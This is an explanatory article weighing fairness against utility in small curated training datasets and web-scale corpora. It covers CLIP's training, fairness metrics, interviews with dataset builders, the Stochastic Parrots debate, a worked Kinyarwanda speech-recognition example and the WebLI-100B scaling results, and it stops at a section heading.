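# Fairness and utility in training data: small curated datasets versus web-scale corpora

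## Training datasets, and what fairness and utility mean for them

A training dataset is the collection of examples from which a machine-learning model learns, such as captioned photographs, pages of text, or X-rays with a doctor's notes. These examples largely determine what the model can do and for whom it works well. There are two broad ways to build a training dataset. People can choose, describe and check the items against stated criteria, which produces a curated dataset, usually a fairly small one. Or they can use software to gather hundreds of millions to many billions of items from the public web, which produces a web-scale corpus. Curation makes it possible to ask permission and to balance who appears. Web-scale gathering produces very capable models and captures more examples of rare groups, but the corpus is too large for anyone to read. Disputes between the two approaches often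 arise because people mean different things by "fair" and "useful".

### How a model learns from examples

Nearly all current models are neural networks, which are layers of simple units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. During training, the model makes a prediction about an example, then an algorithm measures the error and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. This process repeats. A language model usually predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one.

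Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it exposes a model to billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained model on a much smaller dataset, such as a set of radiological images for a model that will work in a hospital. A developer can therefore pretrain on web-scale data and fine-tune on a small, carefully curated dataset. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites evidence that choices made in pretraining greatly affect what a system can do and how it tends to behave, and it describes web-scale data as hard to control.

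Much of the research on fairness and dataset size uses models that connect images with text, and the standard example is OpenAI's CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, the other turns a text into a list of the same length, and the cosine of the angle between the two lists measures how well image and text match. Training takes a batch of *N* pairs and compares every image with every caption. Of the *N* × *N* combinations, *N* are real pairs and the rest are mismatches. If *s*<sub>ij</sub> is the similarity of image *i* and caption *j*, the model's probability that they belong together is

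$$p(j \mid i) = \frac{\exp(k\,s_{ij})}{\sum_{m=1}^{N}\exp(k\,s_{im})}$$

where *k* is a scaling factor that the model also learns. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the average of −log *p*(*i* | *i*) over the batch, averaged again with the same calculation run from captions to images. So the real pairs move together and the mismatches move apart. With batches of 32,768 pairs, each step involves more than a billion combinations.

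After training, CLIP can sort photographs into categories for which it had no labelled examples, which is called zero-shot classification. A user writes a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a dog" or "a photo of a cat", and picks the one that lies closest to the image. On ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, zero-shot CLIP matched ResNet-50, an older standard network, without using any of the 1.28 million images that ResNet-50 was trained on.

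The captions are the only supervision. If people on the web write "nurse" beside pictures of women more often than beside pictures of men, a model that places pictures of women nearer to "nurse" will have a lower loss, because the loss formula does not distinguish facts about a picture from the habits of the people who wrote the captions.

### From ten thousand images to 240 trillion tokens

Many web-scale corpora begin with Common Crawl, a nonprofit that Gil Elbaz founded in 2007. Its software visits web pages, respecting site owners' requests to stay away, and the nonprofit publishes a free archive of them about once a month. The October 2026 archive holds 2.16 billion pages. It is a sample of the web, and it lacks pages that require a login, including a lot of social media, as *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out.

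The smallest of the datasets compared here is FHIBE, a set of photographs collected at Sony AI with the consent of the 1,981 people in them (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025, *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*). It was made for testing models and is far too small to pretrain one. LAION, a community project, built two open collections from Common Crawl, LAION-400M (Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues, 2021, *LAION-400M*) and the larger LAION-5B (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022, *LAION-5B*). *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Google's WebLI-100B. For text, *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes DCLM-Pool, which was extracted from all Common Crawl data before 2023.

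| Dataset | Contents | Size relative to FHIBE | Time to view it at one item per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHIBE | 10,318 images | 1 | under 3 hours |
| LAION-400M | 413 million image-text pairs | 40,000 | 13 years |
| LAION-5B | 5.85 billion image-text pairs | 570,000 | 185 years |
| WebLI-100B | 100 billion image-text pairs | 9.7 million | 3,200 years |
| DCLM-Pool | 200 billion documents (240 trillion tokens) | 19 million | 6,300 years |

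The last figure overstates how fast a person can read. A document in DCLM-Pool averages 1,200 tokens, which takes several minutes to read, so one person would need more than a million years to read the whole pool. Developers do not normally train on an entire pool of this kind. Typical training sets for language models run from 200 billion to 20 trillion tokens, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*.

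This spread is fairly recent. In the 2010s, image-text research relied on datasets such as MS-COCO and Visual Genome, which each held roughly 100,000 training photos labelled by crowdworkers. Conceptual Captions then contained about three million pairs, collected from the web and cleaned automatically. In 2021, OpenAI used 400 million pairs for CLIP but kept them private, and LAION set out to build a comparable dataset that everyone could use. Text datasets grew too, from the 160 billion tokens of Google's C4 in 2019 to DCLM-Pool five years later.

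### Fairness of the dataset

A dataset can be fair or unfair before anyone trains a model on it. In *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets*, Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues (2024) used interviews with dataset builders to identify three dimensions of fairness. Fairness of composition concerns who and what is in the data, and whether it represents a diverse range of people. Fairness of process concerns how the people involved are treated, including pay for those who appear in the data or label it, and recognition for those who assemble it. Fairness of release concerns whether the dataset is documented and open to others.

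A dataset can do well on one of these and badly on another. LAION-5B does well on release because anyone can search it for faults, but the people in its pictures did not consent and were not paid. WebLI-100B covers a huge variety of places and languages, but Google has not released it, so outsiders cannot inspect its image-text pairs. FHIBE's subjects agreed to take part, were paid and can withdraw their images.

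### Four meanings of "fair" for the model

Most people who ask for a fair dataset also want something from the model that comes out of it. The commonest demand is equal accuracy. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, write it as

$$P(h(X)=Y \mid A=a) = P(h(X)=Y \mid A=a')$$

for every pair of groups *a* and *a′*, where *h*(*X*) is the model's answer, *Y* the right answer and *A* the person's group. The size of the departure from equality is the performance disparity, or simply the gap.

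Another demand is for high worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the group where the model does worst. It matters because average accuracy can hide poor results for small groups. If a group makes up 2% of a test and its accuracy falls from 90% to 40%, overall accuracy drops by only one percentage point. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) documented networks with high average accuracy that consistently failed on atypical groups. Training aimed at the worst group, combined with strong limits on how closely the network could fit its training data, raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on three tasks while average accuracy stayed high.

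The gap can improve while the worst-group figure gets worse, or the reverse. In an invented example, 80% of a model's users belong to group A and 20% to group B, and a developer is considering two replacements for the model.

| Model | Group A | Group B | Average | Gap | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 90% | 70% | 86% | 20 points | 70% |
| Replacement with more web data | 97% | 74% | 92.4% | 23 points | 74% |
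| Replacement tuned for equality | 70% | 69% | 69.8% | 1 point | 69% |

More web data improves the answers for both groups but widens the gap between them, so a developer who tracks only the gap would reject the change. The model tuned for equality nearly closes the gap but gives both groups worse answers. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down, and they argue that the usual fairness methods make it more likely because they measure only equality. In cancer screening, it would mean missing more cancers in one group without helping the other. Weak models can also look fair without any tuning. On a set of chest X-rays, *FairLLaVA* (2026) shows small gaps between demographic groups for several general and medical models that wrote much worse reports overall than the best systems.

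The gap can still be useful where people compete for the same job or loan, because a group that falls further behind may lose out even as its own accuracy rises. But the gap is hard to interpret without each group's accuracy. Tan and colleagues add a no-harm condition, under which a fairness method may not raise any group's expected error above that of a well-trained ordinary model. With the current model as the baseline, the web-data replacement meets this condition and the equalised one fails it.

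Neither kind of accuracy measures harmful associations. Wang and colleagues test for association bias by showing a model pictures of men and women and checking whether it prefers "secretary" or "manager" for each. There is no right answer, so accuracy can't measure this bias. Xiang and colleagues found a related pattern when they tested CLIP on FHIBE. It gave a gender-neutral label to people with he/him pronouns with probability 0.69, compared with 0.38 for people with she/her pronouns, as if men were the default. CLIP was also more likely to predict a rural setting for people of African or Asian ancestry.

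Equal treatment is not enough here either. *FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) tested models on questions about hiring, law and healthcare, including some that cannot be answered from a picture of a person. The weakest model answered 99% of these unanswerable questions, inferring things like illness or threat from appearance. A model that does this at the same rate for every group has no gap between groups. Small gaps can also mislead. If a model wrongly labels 1% of one group and 4% of another as threatening, the gap is only three percentage points, but the model mislabels members of the second group four times as often.

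The remaining meaning is coverage of many cultures and languages, such as whether a model recognises a kitchen stove in a poor household or a landmark outside the countries that dominate the web, and whether it works in Telugu or Maori. Researchers test this with collections such as Dollar Street, which shows household items from homes at different income levels, and Crossmodal-3600, which has captions in 36 languages for 3,600 images. Coverage overlaps with worst-group accuracy, but that measure includes only the groups in the test, and most of the world's languages are in neither collection. In the WebLI-100B experiment, training on ten times as many pairs improved coverage but left the associations between gender and occupation about the same.

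### Utility, and for whom

The utility of a dataset is how much it helps to produce a model that performs well and that people will use. Researchers usually measure the first half. Li and colleagues hold the training recipe fixed, change only the dataset, and score the resulting language models on 53 tasks that range from mathematics to common-sense reasoning. Because guessing earns more on some tasks than on others, they rescale each score:

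$$\text{centred accuracy} = \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

On a task with four answer options, 25% accuracy, the level expected from random guessing, becomes a score of 0, and 62.5% becomes 0.5. Datasets are then ranked by their average score across all tasks. This is a good way to compare them because score differences come from the data, not from a better network or a longer training run.

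But the average gives every task the same weight, and no actual community values them all equally. A farm advice service in Swahili might care about two of the 53 tasks, or none. It needs a model that understands farmers' questions and gets local crops right, and a dataset could rise in the ranking without helping with either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a wider "evaluation gap", in which benchmark results often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice, and it notes that current systems do worse in languages that are less common in their training data. For a particular community, then, utility and fairness of coverage are nearly the same thing, and fairness and utility conflict most when utility means the average score.

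### Size and care

A dataset's size is not a reliable guide to how carefully it was made. Xiang and colleagues compared FHIBE with 27 image datasets of people that researchers had used in fairness evaluations. Most came from scraped web images, only four mentioned consent, and the creators of seven well-known ones had withdrawn them. Two of the 27, FACET and MIAP, are small by current standards, with about 32,000 and 14,000 images, but the people in them did not consent.

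Large datasets are often heavily filtered. Li and colleagues cut their pool of 240 trillion tokens to a training set of 3.8 trillion, or 1.6%. Schuhmann and colleagues built LAION-5B from about 50 billion candidate image-text pairs, using CLIP to discard those whose text matched the image poorly. Such a filter checks only one property of each item, so it can keep a picture of someone who never agreed to be included, or a caption that is an insult. Schuhmann and colleagues wrote that LAION-5B was "not a finished data product" and advised against using it in deployed applications without a careful study of the resulting models' behaviour and biases. By then the makers of Stable Diffusion, a publicly available image generator, had trained it on subsets of the data.

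## Deciding what a dataset is for and how large it should be

Once LAION-5B was public, its makers had no control over how people used it. Builders have the most control before they collect anything, when they can still choose the dataset's purpose and size. They disagree about these choices, and many are torn between a small curated dataset and a web-scale one.

### Interviews with thirty dataset builders

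Interviews that Zhao and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024 give some idea of how dataset builders think about size. Between November 2023 and March 2024, the team interviewed 30 people for 45 to 60 minutes each. Participants had to have built at least one dataset meant to be fair, by their own definition of "fair". The team first approached creators of public datasets, then advertised on social media and mailing lists and asked participants to suggest others. Of the 204 people they contacted, 95 never replied, 51 declined and 28 did not qualify.

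Several participants described scoping, the choice of a dataset's purpose and extent, as a balance between fairness and utility. One participant said they would ideally "design smaller datasets for smaller models for specific applications", because a single model for all of South Asia would fail in such a varied region. Another thought datasets with billions of entries were too large to oversee, and said nobody could find each person in a billion photographs of faces and ask whether they agreed to be included.

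Others doubted that small datasets would matter. A participant from industry called this an "age of scale" and was "a bit skeptical" that people would train on fair datasets unless they were very large. An academic saw technical reasons for large open datasets and ethical reasons against them. Two participants had moved towards building small evaluation sets, for testing models rather than training them.

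These remarks show that the dilemma exists, but not how common it is. Zhao and colleagues cite only eight of the 30 participants on scoping and do not count how many shared each view. Nineteen participants worked in North America, eight in Europe, and one each in Latin America, West Africa and South Asia. Only four worked in industry, which builds many of the largest corpora. All the participants had already chosen to build a fair dataset, so the study provides little evidence about people who considered it and decided against it.

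### The case for small datasets

The argument for keeping datasets small is that fairness depends on context, judging context takes human attention, and less attention is available for each item as a dataset grows. On this view, builders should collect only what people can examine and document.

The best-known version of this argument comes from Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. They call a language model a "stochastic parrot" because, in their view, it strings words together by probability without access to meaning. The phrase has since spread beyond the paper, and *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* complains that people use it for several different arguments at once. Their argument about training data does not depend on whether models understand anything.

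Bender and colleagues argue that a corpus as large as the web does not necessarily represent everyone, contrary to a common assumption. People are left out at several stages, from who gets online to how the collected text is filtered. Young people and people in rich countries are online more than others. OpenAI collected the training data for GPT-2, an early language model, by following links from the discussion site Reddit, where 67% of American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's editors found that only 8.8% to 15% were women or girls. Harassment drives some people off the large sites, and those who set up their own sites are harder to find. For example, a crawler is less likely to reach a blog by older people about age discrimination if few pages link to it.

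Collecting more from the same sources does not repair this. Suppose someone uses *n* randomly chosen Reddit users to estimate the share of men in the American population. The expected squared error is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

where *b* is the difference between Reddit's share of men and the population's, and σ² is the variance between individual users. A larger sample shrinks the second term and leaves *b* untouched, so the estimate settles near 67% whether the sample has ten thousand members or ten million. *The Cake that is Intelligence and Who Gets to Bake it* (2025) applies the same distinction to training: random labelling mistakes can average out in a large dataset, but systematic correlations carry bias "at any scale".

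#### Fairness depends on context

Nearly all of the 30 interviewees agreed with this premise. One noted that fairness research often deals with race as Americans understand it, which does not fit a South Asian country. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) likewise describes the potential harms of datasets as "subtle, localized, and complex".

But a general-purpose model has no single context. *The Pile* (2021), which presents an 800-gigabyte text collection for training language models, accepts that suitable data varies "wildly" with the application. It therefore favours documenting worrying material and leaving it in, so that users can decide for themselves. *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots* (Goldberg, 2021) gives a supporting example. A model that has never seen a slur cannot recognise one, so a dataset without slurs would be useless for detecting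 abuse.

Goldberg also asks whether a model should reflect language as people use it or the world as the model's makers think it should be, and he considers both defensible. But a web corpus doesn't straightforwardly offer the first option because, as a reader replied below his post, web text is not a natural sample of how people use language. The premise holds despite these objections, though it helps people building a single-purpose dataset much more than those building a general one.

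#### Judging context takes human attention

Archivists have long made such judgements, and Jo and Gebru (2019), in *Lessons from Archives*, propose that dataset builders learn from them. Jo and Gebru place collecting methods on a scale from "laissez-faire", such as web scraping, to "interventionist", as practised by the Hoover Archives at Stanford, which collect material on twentieth-century wars and revolutions.

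At Hoover, a committee writes a mission statement that fixes the topics of concern, then a collection policy that sets out what to look for and where. Archivists appraise each possible acquisition for rarity, authenticity and fit with the mission. Staff then review the accepted material by folder or document and can still discard items that are irrelevant or would invade someone's privacy. Archivists record these decisions. Jo and Gebru found nothing comparable in machine learning, where builders often start from whatever is available.

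Jo and Gebru wrote a mission statement for WebText, the GPT-2 training set, because OpenAI had never published one. WebText held 8 million documents linked from Reddit posts with at least three net upvotes. The statement describes it as a dataset for experiments with language models, unsuitable for commercial use and collected with almost no human intervention. They then drafted a statement for a companion dataset of English spoken by Americans who seldom write online, varied by class, education, age and immigration status. This second statement makes a vague concern about bias specific by identifying whose speech to collect. The dataset's builders would record oral histories, approach community archives and send recording kits to rural areas.

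Software tools such as those in *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) can find patterns in corpora too large for anyone to read, but someone still has to choose what to look for. Bender and colleagues similarly argue that to test a model for bias automatically, the tester must know beforehand which social groups matter, and that differs between cultures.

AI agents can also select data. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), 10,000 examples chosen by an agent gave up to 71% of the improvement from fine-tuning on all 665,000. But the agent was choosing for performance, and the paper lists reduced human oversight among the risks, so perhaps nobody has looked at the smaller dataset.

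#### Attention per item falls as size grows

This premise is arithmetic. Suppose ten people each spend 1,600 hours a year examining a dataset, or 16,000 hours in total.

| Items in the dataset | Time available for each item |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 96 minutes |
| 1 million | 58 seconds |
| 400 million | 0.14 seconds |
| 5.85 billion | 0.01 seconds |

The table shows what is possible, but builders do not always examine a dataset carefully, even when it is small enough to make that practical. BookCorpus, a collection of 11,038 books from the web, became a common training set for language models. A simple program could compare every book in it with every other. Yet its creators documented it sparsely, and years later *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (2021) reported that only 7,185 of the books were unique.

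#### Collecting only what people can document

Bender and colleagues warn of "documentation debt", which arises when a dataset is undocumented and too large to document afterwards. They recommend that researchers budget for documentation from the start and "only collect as much data as can be thoroughly documented within that budget".

Taken literally, the rule would exclude nearly every current language model. The ten people in the example above could read about 290 million tokens in a year at about 300 tokens a minute. The smallest typical training sets for language models hold about 200 billion tokens, roughly 700 times as many. Bender and colleagues might accept this, since they question whether the field needs ever larger language models.

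Even a web-scale corpus can be partly documented, so "too large to document" is an overstatement. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) describes Google's web-scale corpus C4 after its release and reports a significant amount of machine-generated text, such as machine translations. This documentation is useful, though it falls far short of an archivist's knowledge of each folder. *A Canary in the AI Coal Mine* (2024) adds that some of the documentation debt is deliberate, because developers avoid releasing information about their training data, which they can do with a dataset of any size.

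Good documentation can also hide problems in a small dataset. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) examines XTREMESPEECH, a collection of extreme speech from four countries with otherwise exemplary documentation. The labels in its Kenyan portion had a kappa of 0.13, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Because the documentation covered the collection as a whole, a reader could easily have assumed that the Kenyan labels were as reliable as the others.

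Goldberg argues that Bender and colleagues show that size is not enough to ensure diversity and quality, but not that size is bad. He sees no reason to expect a large amount of high-quality data to be worse than a small amount. This seems right. The remaining case for small datasets is about budgets, since with a fixed number of staff, every additional item takes attention away from the rest. A builder who can pay for more examination can justify a larger dataset.

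#### Whose judgement?

Small curated datasets have a weakness, which is that a few people decide what goes in. In *The Slodderwetenschap (Sloppy Science) of Stochastic Parrots*, Lissack (2021) accuses Bender and colleagues of listing harms without weighing benefits, and of assuming that someone is wise enough to curate. He expects curated data to lose weak signals, meaning faint patterns whose importance nobody has yet noticed, and he fears that curation could turn into censorship. The article is polemical, but his worry about curators is serious. Categories that seem natural to one generation can look arbitrary to the next. For example, the United States census offered three racial categories in 1860 and eight in 1890, including "Quadroon" and "Octoroon".

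Jo and Gebru concede that highly selective collecting concentrates power among the people who choose the data. They propose spreading the decisions over several people and stages, which still divides power more widely than having one engineer compile a dataset. Some companies may be moving in this direction. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reports that practitioners are increasingly aware that data labelers should come from varied backgrounds.

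Web-scale collection has the same problem. A few people at OpenAI decided that three upvotes on Reddit made a page worth learning from, and that decision shaped all of WebText. The curator of a small dataset can at least write such assumptions down, item by item if necessary, and let others dispute them.

Even excellent curation may only reduce a model's biases, not remove them. Language Log's *Stochastic parrots extended* presents a 2024 paper by the linguist Philip Resnik, who argues that harmful biases are inevitable given how developers currently design large language models.

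### The case for very large datasets

Supporters of scale also argue that general capability needs a great deal of data, that a fair dataset changes little if nobody trains on it, and that rare groups appear in useful numbers only in very large collections.

#### General capability needs much data

Bender and colleagues, who are critics of scale, report that training sets grew from 16 gigabytes for Google's BERT in 2019 to 570 gigabytes for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. They expect this growth to continue as long as it correlates with better performance.

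But not everyone who needs a capable model has to collect that much. Bender and colleagues cite an experiment with ELMo, an early pretrained language model, on the task of working out who did what to whom in a sentence. With ELMo, a system trained on 1% of the labelled data matched the older method trained on 10%. Training ELMo itself took a lot of text, but everyone who built on it could manage with less. The agent-selected examples above also improved a model that already existed. So the premise applies to whoever pretrains the base model, but not to a hospital or newspaper that adapts it.

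#### A dataset that nobody trains on changes little

The evidence here is thin. It consists mainly of the industry participant's doubt about fair datasets and another interviewee's more general remark to Zhao and colleagues that most public datasets go unused. That interviewee also said the popular ones come from a very small group of elite universities with close ties to industry, which suggests that reputation matters as well as size. Use is also hard to measure, because a paper may be cited for its ideas rather than its data.

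A dataset can also have an effect without anyone training on it. Testing CLIP on FHIBE, for example, showed that the model tends to treat men as the default. Such a finding leads to a better model only if a developer acts on it. One interviewee described clients who saw that 99% of their customers would be fine and asked why they should care about the last 1%.

#### Rare groups appear in useful numbers only at scale

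If a group makes up a share *p* of the source, a random collection of *N* items will contain about *pN* examples of it. If the group accounts for one item in 100,000, a random collection of 10,000 items will probably contain no examples, while one of 400 million items will contain about 4,000.

Even a carefully balanced small dataset soon runs short of examples for each combination of traits. Suppose 10,000 photographs are divided equally among five regions, four age bands, three genders and six skin tones. Each of the 360 combinations then has about 28 photographs. If the builder also wants four times of day, each combination has only about seven. An interviewee who builds image datasets had run into this problem: "Once you clamp on one, the other one goes away."

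A builder can also include a rare group by looking for it directly. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022) describes Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, which was trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet. Most of the audio was in English, and most other languages had less than 1,000 hours each. The amount of data for a language predicted Whisper's accuracy in it very well. The paper concludes that a targeted effort to collect rarer languages could greatly improve average performance while adding little to the total amount of data. If a community puts nothing online, targeted collection is the only way to include it.

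Targeted collection is also limited because the builder must know whom to look for. A very large corpus will include dialects, trades and family arrangements that no planner thought to list. This is the best part of Lissack's point about weak signals, and a good reason to train a general model on more than a curated dataset.

#### Consent is a separate matter

Consent is only loosely related to dataset size, though people often count it as an argument for small datasets. FACET and MIAP are small, and the people in them never consented. *Large vocabulary speech recognition for languages of Africa* (2022) describes how Google used voice search recordings from users who had opted in to help improve its speech technology. Google also used recordings from Mozilla Common Voice, whose volunteers read sentences aloud, with about 2,000 hours in Kinyarwanda alone. But it took other training audio from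 public YouTube videos.

How easily a dataset builder can ask people for permission depends on how the data is collected. Asking each person is easy, even with millions of people, if they submit the data themselves. If the builder instead copies pictures of strangers from the web, asking is hard for ten thousand people and hopeless for a billion.

### Matching size to purpose

Much of the disagreement shrinks once the builder has decided what the dataset is for. An evaluation set can be small, because its size depends on the precision that the builder wants and not on how much data went into the model. To measure an accuracy *p* to within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, a builder needs about

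$$n = p(1-p)\left(\frac{1.96}{m}\right)^2$$

independent examples from each group. For an accuracy near 90% and a margin of three percentage points, that is 384. Twenty groups would need about 7,700 examples, which a team can examine one by one. The interviewees who turned to evaluation sets had found a place where care and usefulness hardly conflict.

A dataset for a single application can also be fairly small if a suitable pretrained model exists. The builder knows the users and can find out what counts as fair treatment for them. Even Lissack agrees that curation can bring efficiencies and "better results" when the uses are known in advance.

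Very large datasets are hard to avoid when building a general model. The builder cannot list all the model's uses or judge each document against them. Bender and colleagues reply that the builder can still consider who the likely uses would affect, and this seems a reasonable minimum. Meeting that minimum leads to a corpus with a stated purpose, a record of sources and exclusions, and extra data collection for groups that the web covers badly.

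### A speech recogniser for Kinyarwanda

Suppose a network of clinics in Rwanda wants software to transcribe telephone calls in Kinyarwanda. Before collecting any data, the clinics write down what the system must do and for whom. *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (2020) recommends recording this in a data requirements document, then finding the gaps with a "pre-mortem", in which the team imagines that the project has failed and works backwards to the causes. The team might imagine that the software misheard older callers on poor lines or garbled the names of medicines, and would then add a data requirement for each failure.

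The clinics then build the evaluation set. The usual measure is the word error rate,

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

where *S*, *D* and *I* are the numbers of words that the system substitutes, deletes and wrongly inserts, and *N* is the number of words the caller said. Words from one caller are not independent, so the number of callers matters more than the number of words. If error rates vary between callers with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, 100 callers per group give a margin of about two points. Four groups (younger and older, urban and rural) with three minutes from each caller make 20 hours of audio.

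For training, the clinics would fine-tune a pretrained model such as Whisper. Two studies suggest how much speech they might need. In *How much speech data is necessary for ASR in African languages?* (2025), Akera, Nafula and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper on between 1 and 1,400 hours of Kinyarwanda. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models for African Languages* (2025) covers 13 languages and several models, including MMS, a multilingual speech model from Meta.

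| Study | Language and model | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Akera and colleagues | Kinyarwanda, Whisper | under 13% with 50 hours, under 10% with 200 |
| *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models* | Kinyarwanda, Whisper | 100% with 1 hour, 32.37% with 200 |
| *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models* | Swahili, Whisper | 51.33% with 1 hour, 16.88% with 400 |
| *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Models* | Bambara, MMS | 72.2% with 1 hour, 19.0% with 20 |

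The results for Kinyarwanda conflict. With 200 hours, Akera and colleagues report fewer than one error per ten words, while the benchmark reports about one in three. The benchmark's explanation for its poor result is a possible mismatch between the pretraining and fine-tuning data, but different test recordings or spelling rules could also produce the gap. The studies agree more closely on how accuracy improves with more data. In the benchmark, most of the improvement came within the first 50 hours, and Akera and colleagues considered 50 hours enough for practical use.

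The clinics should choose a dataset size by testing rather than taking a number from the literature. They could fine-tune with 10, 20, 50 and then 100 hours of speech, and measure the error rate for each group of callers every time. If error rates are higher for older rural callers, the next recordings should come from them. The clinics can stop when another batch no longer lowers the error rate for the worst-off group. One person can listen to 50 hours of speech in little more than a working week, so people can check every recording in a dataset of this size.

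Nobody at the clinics can listen to all 680,000 hours of audio used to train Whisper, which would take one person about 340 working years. They accept that part of the data unexamined and rely mainly on their 20 hours of test calls to catch any faults that came with it.

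## Estimating what more web data buys, and for which groups

The clinics in Rwanda could start from a model that someone else pretrained. Whoever pretrains it has to decide how much web data is enough, such as whether a hundred billion image-text pairs would be worth the effort when ten billion are already available. Researchers try to predict the benefit of adding data with scaling laws, which are formulas for how a model's error falls as its training data grows. Developers usually apply them to average error, which is a poor guide to how the extra data will affect a particular group.

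### The scaling law

The usual formula is

$$f(x) = \alpha x^{-c} + \varepsilon$$

where *x* is the amount of data and *f*(*x*) is the error rate. The last term, ε, is the error that remains however much data the builder adds. It covers mistakes in the test, pictures that nobody could identify, and anything that the source never contains. The first term is the removable error. The constant α sets how much of it there is to begin with, and the exponent *c* sets how fast it shrinks.

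Ten times as much data multiplies the removable error by 10<sup>−*c*</sup>. If *c* is 0.5, each tenfold increase cuts the remaining removable error by 68%, and if *c* is 0.2, by 37%. In both cases, less removable error remains after each increase, so the next tenfold increase produces a smaller improvement.

An average can level off long before the error on rare concepts does. Suppose, as a simplification, that the error on each concept depends only on how many examples of it the model has seen. If concept *k* makes up a share *p*<sub>k</sub> of the data and a share *w*<sub>k</sub> of the test, the average error with *N* training pairs is

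$$\bar f(N) = \sum_k w_k\left[\alpha\,(p_k N)^{-c} + \varepsilon\right]$$

In an invented case, α is 10, *c* is 0.5 and ε is 5%. Each common concept makes up 1% of the data, each rare concept makes up one pair in ten million, and common concepts make up 99% of the test.

| | Error with 10 billion pairs | Error with 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Common concept (100 million examples, then 1 billion) | 5.1% | 5.0% |
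| Rare concept (1,000 examples, then 10,000) | 36.6% | 15.0% |
| Average on the test | 5.4% | 5.1% |

A builder who looked only at the average would see an improvement of 0.3 percentage points and probably stop at ten billion pairs, even though the error on rare concepts had more than halved. *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* (2023) argues that scaling laws in general can hide such differences by relying on averages, and that communities may also disagree about which performance measure to average.

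The formula has three unknowns, so a builder can estimate it from errors at three sizes. If *f*<sub>1</sub>, *f*<sub>2</sub> and *f*<sub>3</sub> are the errors with *x*, 10*x* and 100*x* examples, then

$$r = \frac{f_2 - f_3}{f_1 - f_2} = 10^{-c}$$

and the next tenfold increase should lower the error by *r* × (*f*<sub>2</sub> − *f*<sub>3</sub>). This is a rough method. Three measurements always fit three unknowns perfectly, so nothing in the calculation warns the builder if one of the measurements is off.

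### One, ten and a hundred billion pairs

The largest published test of this kind for image-text models is the WebLI-100B experiment by Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They compared their full set of 100 billion pairs with random samples of 1% and 10%, which had the same make-up. They removed harmful images and personal information but applied no quality or language filter. On each dataset they trained base (B), large (L) and huge (H) versions of SigLIP, a close relative of CLIP. The H model has about 600 million weights.

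Every model trained on 100 billion examples, counting repeats. That meant one pass through the largest dataset, ten through the 10 billion pairs, and a hundred through the 1 billion pairs. The models therefore used equal computing power and differed only in how varied their examples were. This matters because in many comparisons the model with more data also trains for longer.

The tests that Wang and colleagues call "Western-centric" include ImageNet and COCO Captions, a test of matching photographs with their captions. The cultural tests include Dollar Street, which shows household items from homes at different incomes; GeoDE, which has photographs of everyday objects from six world regions; and a set of landmarks. In some cultural tests the model identifies what is in the picture, and in others, called geolocation, it identifies where the picture was taken, after being given ten labelled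 examples per place. The table gives error rates for the H model.

| Test | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion | 100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, naming the object | 29.6% | 25.6% | 24.9% |
| COCO, finding the caption for an image | 48.6% | 42.0% | 42.5% |
| Dollar Street, naming the object | 50.0% | 48.6% | 47.4% |
| Dollar Street, geolocation | 64.6% | 59.1% | 53.7% |
| GeoDE, naming the country | 56.9% | 50.2% | 47.6% |
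| Landmarks, naming the landmark | 48.1% | 40.1% | 38.8% |
| Captions in 7 low-resource languages | 86.6% | 73.7% | 70.9% |
| Captions in the other languages | 53.4% | 43.1% | 41.8% |

Increasing the training data from 1 to 10 billion pairs reduced ImageNet error by four percentage points, and increasing it to 100 billion reduced error by another 0.7. By the three-point method, a trillion pairs would reduce it by about 0.1 more. Dollar Street geolocation improved by 5.5 points with the first increase and 5.4 with the second. Across all the Western-centric tests, the difference between 10 and 100 billion pairs was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.9). It was significant on the cultural tests (*p* = 0.002), but those six tests are not independent because they draw on only three collections of photographs.

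Wang and colleagues conclude that 100 billion pairs are "vital for building truly inclusive multimodal systems". The results for languages partly support this, but those for places and incomes support it much less.

### Does the extra data explain the gain?

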